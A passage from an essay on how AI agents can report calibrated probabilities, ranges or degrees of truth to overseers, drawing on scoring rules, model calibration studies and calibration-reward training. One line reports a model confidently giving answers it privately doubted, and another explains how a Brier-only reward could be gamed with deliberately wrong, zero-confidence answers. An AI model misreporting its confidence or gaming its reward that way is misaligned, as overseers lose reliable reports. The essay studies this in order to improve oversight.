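For the Brier score, the formula gives P(x) = x, so the report is already a probability. An agent might instead report on a scale from −1 to 1, like MYCIN's certainty factors, with a penalty of (1 − x)² if the statement is true and (1 + x)² if it is false. The formula then gives P(x) = (1 + x)/2, so a report of 0.4 is a probability of 0.7 on a different scale.

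The proof generalises de Finetti's. If the transformed reports for a claim and its negation don't add up to 1, the agent can change both slightly and lower its total penalty whichever is true. A similar argument about conditional claims gives the multiplication rule for probabilities.

Lindley assumed that every claim is either true or false and that someone eventually finds out which. He also assumed that the agent gives one number per claim and receives a penalty that depends only on that number and the outcome. The penalty varies smoothly with the number, and the penalties for different claims add up. He further assumed that the agent avoids any set of reports if another set would have a lower total penalty in every outcome. Lindley took the theorem to rule out both fuzzy logic and belief functions as descriptions of uncertainty.

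Supporters of those methods can reject the assumptions. Belief functions and ranges need two numbers per claim, so the assumption that each claim gets one number excludes them from the start. Dropping that assumption has a drawback, since Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no ordinary numerical score is strictly proper for ranges. Fuzzy logicians can object to the first assumption, since no later event settles a degree of truth.

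Adding up penalties is a substantial assumption too. Suppose that exactly one of three diagnoses of a bug is right and the agent has no idea which. Under the total Brier score, it should give each diagnosis one third. If only its largest single penalty mattered, it should give each one 0.5, which would lower that penalty from 0.44 to 0.25. Those reports add up to 1.5, so they aren't probabilities. No fixed formula could convert them into probabilities either, because the agent would also report 0.5 for each of two possible diagnoses, where the probability is one half instead of one third.

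The theorem is therefore most convincing against methods that, like certainty factors, use one number to express belief in a plain fact, such as whether a merge will cause an outage. Whether the code is "clean" may not be a plain fact.

### How good the numbers are now

For years the practical objection to asking language models for probabilities was that the probabilities were poorly calibrated. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the first models tested in early 2025 got under 10% right and had calibration errors above 80%. By August 2025 the errors on its leaderboard ranged from 34% to 89%. The test made models look worse than they were in ordinary use, because its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, and almost any confidence on such questions will look like overconfidence.

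*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the problem in eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were right. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. To measure this precisely, the researchers had models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers took the true probability from American life tables. For guesses within one year, stated confidence was 34% and the true probability was about 10%. For guesses within 20 years, stated confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. The five models that reason before answering had an average calibration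 error of 0.037 on this task, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

The best models of 2026 do well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 private multiple-choice questions, including precise arithmetic, spatial puzzles and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always reported 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, including one of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

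An overseer who accepts only highly confident work needs to know how reliable a model is when it reports its highest confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures calibration error on a task of filling gaps in proofs. Overall error was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.27 for the earlier Gemini 3. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error fell to 0.008 and Claude's to 0.05, while Gemini 3.1's stayed at 0.12. Such an overseer should therefore prefer GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1, even though their overall errors are equal.

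Results are more mixed for agents that have to find their own evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer questions from a folder of financial documents. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident and right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was about 94% confident and right 95% of the time when the folder held only relevant documents, and 89% when it also held irrelevant ones. The test had only 41 questions, and the automatic grader rejected some right answers because of how they were written, so the real gaps may be smaller.

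Language models' longest record of scored probabilities is in forecasting public events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a difficulty-adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024. A year later, Grok 4.20 scored 0.102. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were then still 0.017 ahead. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The leading system also searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models, which is much more work than a coding agent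 does to add a probability to a message.

Even a strong model's report can differ from its actual belief. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model had information about its own doubt that the overseer didn't get. Training with a proper scoring rule should reduce this kind of fault.

### Training models to report honestly

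Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards the right answers. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This scheme doesn't penalize wild guesses, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

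1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

This is the usual reward minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p, which gives p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 0.4 chance earns 0.16.

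The reward for right answers is essential because, under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The choice of proper score also matters, because the logarithmic score is strictly proper but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula, an answer with a 0.5 chance of being right, reported with 0.5 confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

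Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the correct answer would often be uncertain. They tested the model on the same kind of question and on six other sets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Training | Right answers, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Right answers, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
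|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets it halved the error that standard training left, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still large, as the researchers concede. An overseer with a threshold of 0.9 couldn't rely on such numbers.

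The HotpotQA result is also less impressive than its calibration error of 0.03 makes it seem. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 0.621 would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.235. The RLCR model scored 0.21. Much of its improvement therefore came from matching its average confidence to its average accuracy. It also learned, to some extent, to tell its better answers from its worse ones. Its AUROC was 0.69, while the model with standard training scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

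Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from instructing the model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a number. When the researchers left out the analysis, the RLCR model's error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they added the analysis to the model with standard training, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right did nearly as well on HotpotQA as RLCR with the analysis, with an error of 0.07, but this approach requires the developer to train and run two models.

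Other papers apply proper scores differently. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It treats each possible confidence figure as a token and applies the Brier score to the probabilities the model gives these tokens. It proves that the model scores best when it puts all its probability on the figure closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's combined reward and adds the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies the combined rewards that a model can't exploit and finds that they all contain a reward based on the same idea of answering or abstaining at a threshold.

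Training for other purposes doesn't always damage calibration. Tao and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 before and after general training to follow instructions, and the later versions were better at both calibration and ranking. This suggests that the poor calibration after standard reinforcement learning comes from its all-or-nothing reward rather than from further training itself.

### What defenders concede

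The earlier example of the agent that marked every change 0.7 showed that reports can be perfectly calibrated without helping the overseer decide which changes to check. Defenders of probability accept this but answer that calibration is only part of the standard. The Brier score, where lower is better, does favour more informative reports. If 70% of changes are fine, always reporting 0.7 scores 0.21. An agent that could sort the changes into two equal groups, and correctly gave 0.95 to one and 0.45 to the other, would score about 0.15.

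A harder objection to answer is that calibration describes a population of cases, while the overseer has to decide about one. Suppose an agent gives each of 700 changes a 0.9 probability of causing no incident, and 630 of them cause none, so it is perfectly calibrated on the whole set. But 490 of the 500 changes to ordinary pages were fine, compared with only 140 of the 200 changes to the payment system. For the next payment change marked 0.9, the overseer should use 0.7. The tests by Michael and colleagues show that this can happen in practice, because models that are too confident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones can look well calibrated on a mixture. The overseer can check the record separately for payment changes, or for payment changes in unfamiliar code, but each narrower group has fewer past cases to learn from.

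A new kind of task may have no past cases. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, which applies differential equations to curved shapes, and the model gave a probability for each. The researchers dropped 13 that turned out to be already settled or badly stated. For the other 87, the model's average probability was 0.617, which implied about 54 successes, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 0.5 every time.

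Some of this error comes from the way the model chose the problems. If its estimates were noisy, keeping only the conjectures it rated above 0.5 favoured those whose chances it had overestimated. A coding agent that submits a change only when its confidence is high selects its work in a similar way. Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof, which selection doesn't explain. One conjecture to which it had given a probability of 0.9 depended on a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

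The model's ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four (24%) of the 17 conjectures to which it had given a probability of at least 0.75, and five (7%) of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the highest-ranked ones. After the experiment, anyone could also correct the probabilities by scaling them down to match the overall success rate of 10%, but a mathematician who saw a report of 0.8 beforehand had no way of knowing that it needed correcting.

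## The case for ranges and sets of probabilities

The mathematician who saw a report of 0.8 for an unproved conjecture couldn't tell whether the number was a careful estimate or a guess. Supporters of ranges think that all single probabilities have this fault and that better training wouldn't remove it.

### Ignorance and indifference

A single probability does not show an overseer how much evidence is behind it. Suppose someone has tossed a coin a hundred times and about half the tosses came up heads. A coding agent that gives a probability of 0.5 for heads on the next toss has good evidence for that number. The overseer then asks whether another company's undocumented payment system rejects duplicate requests. The agent has never encountered the system and knows nothing that favours either answer, so if it must give a number, it may well say 0.5 again. The overseer sees the same number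 even though the agent is indifferent in the first case, with reason to think the two outcomes equally likely, and ignorant in the second.

The economist John Maynard Keynes described the difference in 1921 as one of weight. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds to the weight of evidence behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the Bayesian reply that a belief with little evidence behind it changes more easily. The same point explains the difference between "about 60%" and "exactly 60%". If someone starts by considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, a head on the first toss moves their probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to about 0.67. After 50 heads and 50 tails, one more head moves it from 0.5 to only about 0.505. Probability theory can therefore distinguish the person's state before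 any tosses from their state after 100, but a report of 0.5 doesn't include what they would believe after another toss.

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley made the stronger claim that when evidence is thin, no single number is the right degree of belief. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) argues against them but gives a good example of such a case. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to appeal to, so 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary as the probability that the next object is toothpaste.

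Levi wrote that in such cases "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary". Walley thought that a lack of information was the most important reason for beliefs to be imprecise. Joyce argued that a reasoner who splits the probability evenly already claims too much, and should instead keep every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude. All three thought that even a perfect reasoner, with unlimited time and computing power, should decline to pick a number given the same evidence about the bag.

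A range can also mean that the reasoner has an exact degree of belief but can't identify it. Levi insisted on distinguishing this from having no exact degree of belief. When a language model reports "0.45 to 0.95", an overseer can't easily tell which of the two applies, or whether the model has any stable belief at all.

Ranges also let a reasoner decline both sides of a bet. Someone with a single probability of 0.5 should be willing to take one side or the other of any bet on the claim. Someone with a range of 0.2 to 0.7 might pay up to 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, sell the same ticket for 0.7 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

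### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published the classic case for treating known and unknown odds differently. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. People first choose between betting that a marble drawn at random will be red and betting that it will be blue. Then they choose between a bet that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on blue or yellow.

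| The bet wins if the marble is | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer red to blue in the first choice, and blue or yellow to red or yellow in the second. In both choices they take the bet whose odds they know. No single assignment of probabilities can justify both preferences. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > b, but the second requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. Someone who compares the bets by their lowest possible chance of winning will make both choices, since 1/3 is more than 0 and 2/3 is more than 1/3.

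It is less clear that people ought to choose this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people treat the urn like a bet in ordinary life, where the person offering it may have rigged the odds. A Bayesian who suspected this could make the same choices with precise probabilities. Some later experiments also found the pattern to be rarer than textbooks imply. Still, the urn choices show that some people care about the difference between known and unknown odds, which is a reason to tell an overseer about it.

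### Credal sets and possibility functions

For the urn, the credal set (the set of admissible distributions) contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 between blue and yellow. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of a claim equals 1 minus the lower probability of its negation. When evidence arrives, the reasoner applies Bayes' theorem to each member separately.

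The set contains more information than the ranges. Blue and yellow each have a range of 0 to 2/3, but only the set includes the constraint that the two probabilities must add up to 2/3. Philosophers often compare a credal set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion.

Ranges can arise even when the agent starts from exact probabilities. In Cheeseman's example, an agent that has an exact probability for each of two claims can work out only a range for the probability that both are true, unless it knows how the claims are related.

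Disagreement between experts is another reason to use sets of probabilities. Suppose one engineer gives each of two faults a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both think the faults are independent. Averaging their opinions gives each fault a probability of 1/2 and gives both together a probability of 5/18, or about 0.28. If the faults were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25, so the average implies a dependence that neither engineer believes in. A credal set that keeps both opinions avoids this.

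A possibility function is a simpler way to describe ignorance. It gives each candidate answer a number from 0 to 1 for how plausible it is. At least one answer must get 1, but the numbers needn't add up to 1. Suppose an agent assigns possibilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.1 to three causes of a bug. Each number is an upper probability, and the lower probability of a cause is 1 minus the possibility of its strongest rival. The first cause therefore has a range of 0.4 to 1, the second 0 to 0.6, and the third 0 to 0.1. If the agent later thinks of a fourth cause, it can assign that cause a possibility without lowering the other three numbers.

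### Choosing with a range

An overseer who receives a range needs a rule for acting on it. Return to the payment page, where accepting a bad change costs 20 and a review costs 2. Add a third option, a trial release to a few customers, which costs 1.5 to set up and another 8 if the change is bad. The agent reports that the probability of the change being safe is between 0.45 and 0.95. The average costs at three points in that range are:

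| Option | At 0.45 | At 0.90 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Review | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trial release | 5.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Under maximin, the overseer chooses the option whose worst case over the credal set is best. The worst cases are 11 for accepting, 2 for a review and 5.9 for a trial, so the overseer orders the review. When the only options are accepting and reviewing, maximin is Chow's rule with the lower probability in place of p, so the overseer accepts only if the bottom of the range is above 0.9.

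Levi's rule, E-admissibility, keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Accepting is best above 0.9 and reviewing is best below it, so both remain. The rule excludes the trial because reviewing is better than the trial below about 0.94, and accepting is better than the trial above about 0.88. Levi let the reasoner use other values to choose between the remaining options.

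A more cautious rule, interval dominance, removes an option only if its best case is worse than another option's worst case. Here it removes nothing, because a review always costs 2, while accepting could cost as little as 1 and a trial as little as 1.9.

Of these rules, only maximin gives this overseer a decision, but it ignores the top of the range. The decision would be the same for 0.45 to 0.50 as for 0.45 to 0.95, so the agent could have reported 0.45 alone. The top of the range matters when the loss comes from the claim being true. For example, an overseer considering discarding the change and having an engineer rewrite it would lose most if the change was fine. An agent that doesn't know which decision its overseer faces therefore has a reason to report both ends.

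### Asking a language model for a range

*Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can report ranges when asked. One example question is which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, which England and Wales hosted together. A model might give each a probability of 0.5 because it knows this, or because it has no idea who the host was.

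They tried three ways of getting a range. The interval prompt asks the model for the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible for each candidate answer. If the lower numbers add up to more than 1, a program repeats the question. The ensemble method asks several models, or one model several times, for ordinary probabilities and takes the lowest and highest as the ends of the range. The possibility prompt asks how plausible an answer is, and separately how plausible it is that some unlisted answer is right.

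They also wrote a betting prompt that returns single probabilities. For each answer, the model names the most it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if that answer is right, and the prices must add up to exactly $1. The prompt includes an instruction to allow for other reasonable readings of the question.

A model's ignorance is hard to measure on real questions, so Yang and colleagues first built a task in which they could control it. GPT-5-mini saw examples of words changed by a hidden rule and had to apply the rule to a new word. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moved the last letter to the front, which turns APPLE into RNCCY. The researchers also made each output letter lower-case with a fixed probability. They ignored capitals when grading, so several spellings counted as right. More examples would help the model work out the rule but couldn't remove the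 randomness in the capitals.

They varied the noise and the number of examples separately. With 80 examples, they raised the noise from 0 to 0.5. The plain confidence reports and the betting prices showed steadily more doubt, while the width of the intervals hardly changed. The possibility scores rose a little. Then they fixed the noise at 0.25 and raised the number of examples from 0 to 80. The model made fewer errors, and its intervals narrowed roughly in step, but its plain confidence stayed low. In this task, at least, the width of the intervals measured what the model had yet to learn, while plain confidence mixed that with randomness that more examples could not remove.

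A third test used GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano together. The gap between their lowest and highest probabilities predicted whether an answer was right much better than the average of the three did.

The results on real questions were less striking. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of three sets, and repeated each test five times. The sets were MMLU-Pro and the unambiguous questions from MAQA and AmbigQA, two collections of factual questions, some with several right answers. The table shows AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. "Top four" is an older prompt that asks the model for its four best answers and a probability for each. Its AUROC uses only the first answer's probability.

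| Model and questions | Plain question | Top four | Interval | Repeated runs | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.681 |
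| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.598 | 0.678 |

Asking GPT-5 for an interval made almost no difference. The gain over the plain question on MMLU-Pro was 0.003, while scores varied by about 0.02 between repetitions, and the top-four prompt did slightly better than the interval. On Gemini, the interval beat the plain question by 0.04 to 0.05 on all three sets. Repeated runs were the best method on GPT-5 but did worse than the plain question on one of Gemini's sets, and they took five times as many calls. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models, and the interval's benefit, which appeared mainly on the weaker model, may not appear on their successors.

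These figures also test only the width of each range, because Yang and colleagues reduced each range to that single score to compare the methods. An answer with a range of 0.90 to 0.95 therefore gets the same score as one with a range of 0.05 to 0.10, although any overseer would treat them differently. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the ends of the ranges are in the right place. If a model halved the width of every range, its ranking of answers, and so its AUROC, would stay the same.

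More surprisingly, the betting prices, which are single probabilities, were best at picking out questions with more than one right answer. Yang and colleagues scored the prices by their entropy, which is high when the model spreads its money evenly over several answers. Asking the model directly for the probability that a question was ambiguous did worse on MAQA. In another test on MAQA, the researchers estimated how evenly each question's answers were spread in a large body of text. The betting prices ranked pairs of questions correctly on this measure 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a score based on sampled answers. The range thus helped identify what the model didn't know, while ordinary probabilities spread over the possible answers were better at identifying ambiguous questions. When both problems were present, multiplying the two scores separated right from wrong answers better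 than any existing method.

The researchers also compared the models' answers with those that various decision rules would have picked from the models' reports. Maximin, which here means choosing the answer whose probability range has the highest lower bound, agreed with the models most often. This suggests some consistency between a model's choices and its ranges. But a model that has already chosen an answer may simply give it a higher lower bound when asked to reflect on it.

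### Building a range from several versions of a model

A range that comes from a prompt depends on how the model interprets words like "plausible" and "defensible". In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) compute ranges from several versions of a model instead of asking for them. They train five adapters (sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour) for one small open model, using different settings and different random samples of the same data. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that the five versions assign to it.

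The system then applies interval dominance, which rules out an answer if its upper probability is below the lower probability of another answer. If only one answer remains, the system commits to it. Otherwise it returns all the remaining answers.

One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. A passage about Diwali mentions that families prepare special holiday meals, and the question asks what they make. The probability of "special" as the first token ranges from 0.029 in one adapter to 0.938 in another, because some adapters are more likely to capitalize the word. The system can't choose a first token, even though the adapters' answers agree about the meals. For open-ended questions, the researchers therefore have the system write out whole answers, group those that all five adapters classify as having the same meaning, and apply the rule to the groups. They raise every group's upper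 probability by the probability of any answers the system didn't write out, which makes the system more cautious.

They tested the method on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all from 2024. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed 73% to 91% of the time and were right 89% to 98% of the time when they did. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, they committed on 31% to 48% of questions. When the researchers replaced each passage with the wrong one, the models committed on only 4% to 8%, which is the behaviour an overseer would want from an agent that has lost track of its evidence.

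Most of the improvement in accuracy came from having five adapters. When Gemma answered only the 80% of CoQA questions it was surest of, the credal version got 85.0% right. Averaging the same five adapters' probabilities into one gave 84.5%, and the model without adapters got 79.5%. The ranges were more useful for detecting wrong passages. They beat the averaged adapters at this on every Gemma test, though not on Qwen.

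Manchingal and colleagues present the lack of a threshold as an advantage, since nobody has to tune one. But their rule almost always agreed with a threshold of 0.5 on the lower probability, which suits someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. For the payment page, where a wrong acceptance loses nine times what a right one saves, the lower probability would have to be at least 0.9. An overseer who received only the committed answers would be relying on the system's choice of how to weigh losses against gains. The researchers also give a version of the rule with adjustable losses, which is maximin again.

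### Elga's pair of bets

Elga thinks ranges fail as guides to action. He imagines offering someone two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, and refusing both brings nothing. Someone who cares only about money and knows that both bets are coming should therefore take at least one.

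A person with a single probability p for rain will always accept at least one of the bets. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p on average, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and Bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every p therefore makes at least one bet worth taking. But suppose the person's range is 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is then worth between −5 and 12.50 on average, and Bet B between −7.50 and 10. E-admissibility permits the person to refuse Bet A because it loses on average at 0.8, and then to refuse Bet B because it loses on average at 0.1. An overseer could make the same mistake by judging one case from the bottom of a range and a related case from the top.

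Elga considers several repairs. First, the person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 0.45. But it would be odd if evidence too thin to support a belief of exactly 0.45 could support a price of exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Second, refusing Bet A could narrow the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that Bet B looks good. But then the person would be changing their mind about the weather without new evidence about it. Third, the person could plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga replies that when Bet B is offered, its payoffs are the same whether or not anyone offered Bet A, and the person cares only about the payoffs.

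Maximin withstands Elga's argument, as Sahlin and Weirich argued in *Unsharp sharpness* and Elga (2012) agreed in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A person who follows maximin looks ahead and sees that if they take Bet A, they will then take Bet B too, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B, because its worst case is a loss, and end with nothing. They therefore take both bets.

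Others defend the freedom to refuse. Levi had already considered a similar case and denied that a rational person must use the same probability for both choices. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem disappears if an imprecise belief is a vague one. On one version of this idea, a vague claim is true if it holds however we make it precise. At least one of the bets is worth taking however we make the belief about rain precise. So on this view it is true that the person should take one of the bets, but it is not true of either bet in particular that they should take it.

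Elga also limited his claim to perfectly rational agents, which he argued would have precise probabilities. He allowed that theories of imprecise belief might still describe how less than ideal agents should act. Language models and their overseers are both less than ideal agents. His argument is still a good reason for an overseer to choose a decision rule before the reports arrive and to apply it to related decisions together.

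### Evidence that widens a range

Learning something can widen a range of probability, an effect theorists call dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether a claim is true. Someone who does know writes whichever is true, the claim or its negation, on the heads side of a fair coin, and the false one on the tails side. They paint over the heads and tails markings, so you can see only the writing, and toss the coin. It lands with the claim facing up.

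Before you looked, your probability for heads was exactly 0.5. Now you know the coin shows heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your probability for heads must equal your probability for the claim, which ranges from 0 to 1. Seeing the negation face up would also have left you with a range of 0 to 1, so you knew in advance that looking would replace your precise probability with that range.

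Running a software test can also turn a precise probability into a wide range. Suppose a change sets an option to either on or off, and the agent gives a probability of 0.5 that this setting is right. A test checks whether the setting matches the one the test's author expected, but the agent has no idea whether the author was right. If the test passes, the change and the test are either both right or both wrong, so the probability that the change is right is now the probability that the test is right. If that could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's probability for the change goes from 0.5 to the same full range.

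The result is less strange when put this way, because a pass is evidence about the change, but whether it counts for or against the change depends on the quality of the test. An agent that thought the test at least 80% likely to be right would move from 0.5 to a range of 0.8 to 1 after a pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two outcomes of White's toss leave different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same, so the set still reflects which outcome you saw. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore two ways to avoid the problem, by changing how the set responds to evidence or by excluding the sets that dilate.

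Dilation causes a problem under maximin, however. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays you 3 if White's coin shows heads and takes 1 from you if it shows tails. Before you look, the bet is worth 1 on average. After you look, you could lose 1 in the worst case, so you would refuse it. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay almost 1 not to look before you bet. Elga's errata mention this willingness to pay to avoid relevant information as a drawback of maximin. It matters to an overseer deciding whether to order another check.

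Dilation also means that an overseer can't treat the width of a range as a measure of how little evidence the agent has. After the test, the agent had more evidence but a wider range. Conflicting evidence has a similar effect. If two equally reliable engineers have studied a change closely and disagree about it, the agent may have a wide range despite having plenty of evidence.

### Where the ends come from

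When evidence is thin, the two endpoints of a range are arbitrary in the same way that Levi, Walley and Joyce said a single probability is. If nothing supports 0.7 over 0.71, it is hard to see what supports a range that starts at 0.45 over one that starts at 0.46. The choice can change the overseer's decision. With maximin and a threshold of 0.9, the overseer merges the change if the range starts at 0.91 and orders a review if it starts at 0.89.

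An agent that starts with the range 0 to 1 to avoid choosing the ends can never learn. A member of the credal set that gives a claim a probability of 0 will still give it 0 after any evidence, and a member that gives it 1 will stay at 1, so the range remains 0 to 1. Walley accepted this as a fair picture of complete ignorance and recommended starting from ranges that are nearly as wide. The exact starting range then matters. If the agent finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, a lower probability of 0.01 rises to about 0.09, but a lower probability of 0.001 rises only to about 0.01.

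The same difficulty arises in practice with language models. Manchingal and colleagues' method uses five adapters, each of which produces a number, and takes the lowest and highest as the ends of the range. Adding a sixth adapter can widen the range for a given answer but never narrow it, so the width depends partly on how many adapters the developer uses. All five also share one underlying model, so they can all reproduce an error that it learned before they were added.

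A defender of ranges can reply that a range can be useful even if its ends aren't exact. An overseer who sees either "0.45 to 0.95" or "0.4 to 0.9" learns that a single figure of 0.7 is a poor guide. A record of outcomes can also show that ranges are too narrow. Manchingal and colleagues sorted multiple-choice answers into 30 groups by confidence and found that the share of right answers fell inside the reported range in 24 of them. The misses were mostly in the most confident groups, where an overseer is most likely to accept an answer without checking it.

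This kind of check can't show that a range is too wide, since a model that always reported 0 to 1 would pass it. Rewarding a model for ranges that are both honest and informative is harder than rewarding it for a single probability. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper score exists for ranges. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use this theorem to argue that Joyce can't both defend ranges and judge beliefs by their closeness to the truth.

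## The case for degrees of truth

Single probabilities and ranges both describe doubt about whether a claim is true. Defenders of degrees of truth think that many claims would be only partly true even if nobody had any doubt left. One example is the claim that the payment-page change with the misleading error message is safe. If the overseer asks for the probability of that claim, the agent has no good answer. It would ignore the message if it answered 1 and everything else if it answered 0, and any number in between would suggest a doubt that it doesn't have.

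### Ngo's nearly right models

The AI researcher Richard Ngo revived the idea in 2024, when he argued against the view that ideal reasoning means giving probabilities to claims that are either true or false. He began with vague words such as "large" and "quiet", then moved to approximations. If a grocery store is 503 metres away, "the store is 500 metres away" is true enough for someone walking there but false for a surveyor. Whether a claim is true can also depend on context. In an example Ngo took from the writer David Chapman, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, hears "yes", can't find it, and learns that it is in the cells of an eggplant. Ngo suggested that degrees of truth could run from "false in almost any sense" to "true in almost any sense".

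His main interest was in scientific models. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so physicists don't think it is exactly true. Newton's mechanics is further from the truth, and Aristotle's is further still. If a probability measures belief that a model is exactly right, all three should get a probability near zero, which doesn't show which models are closer to the truth.

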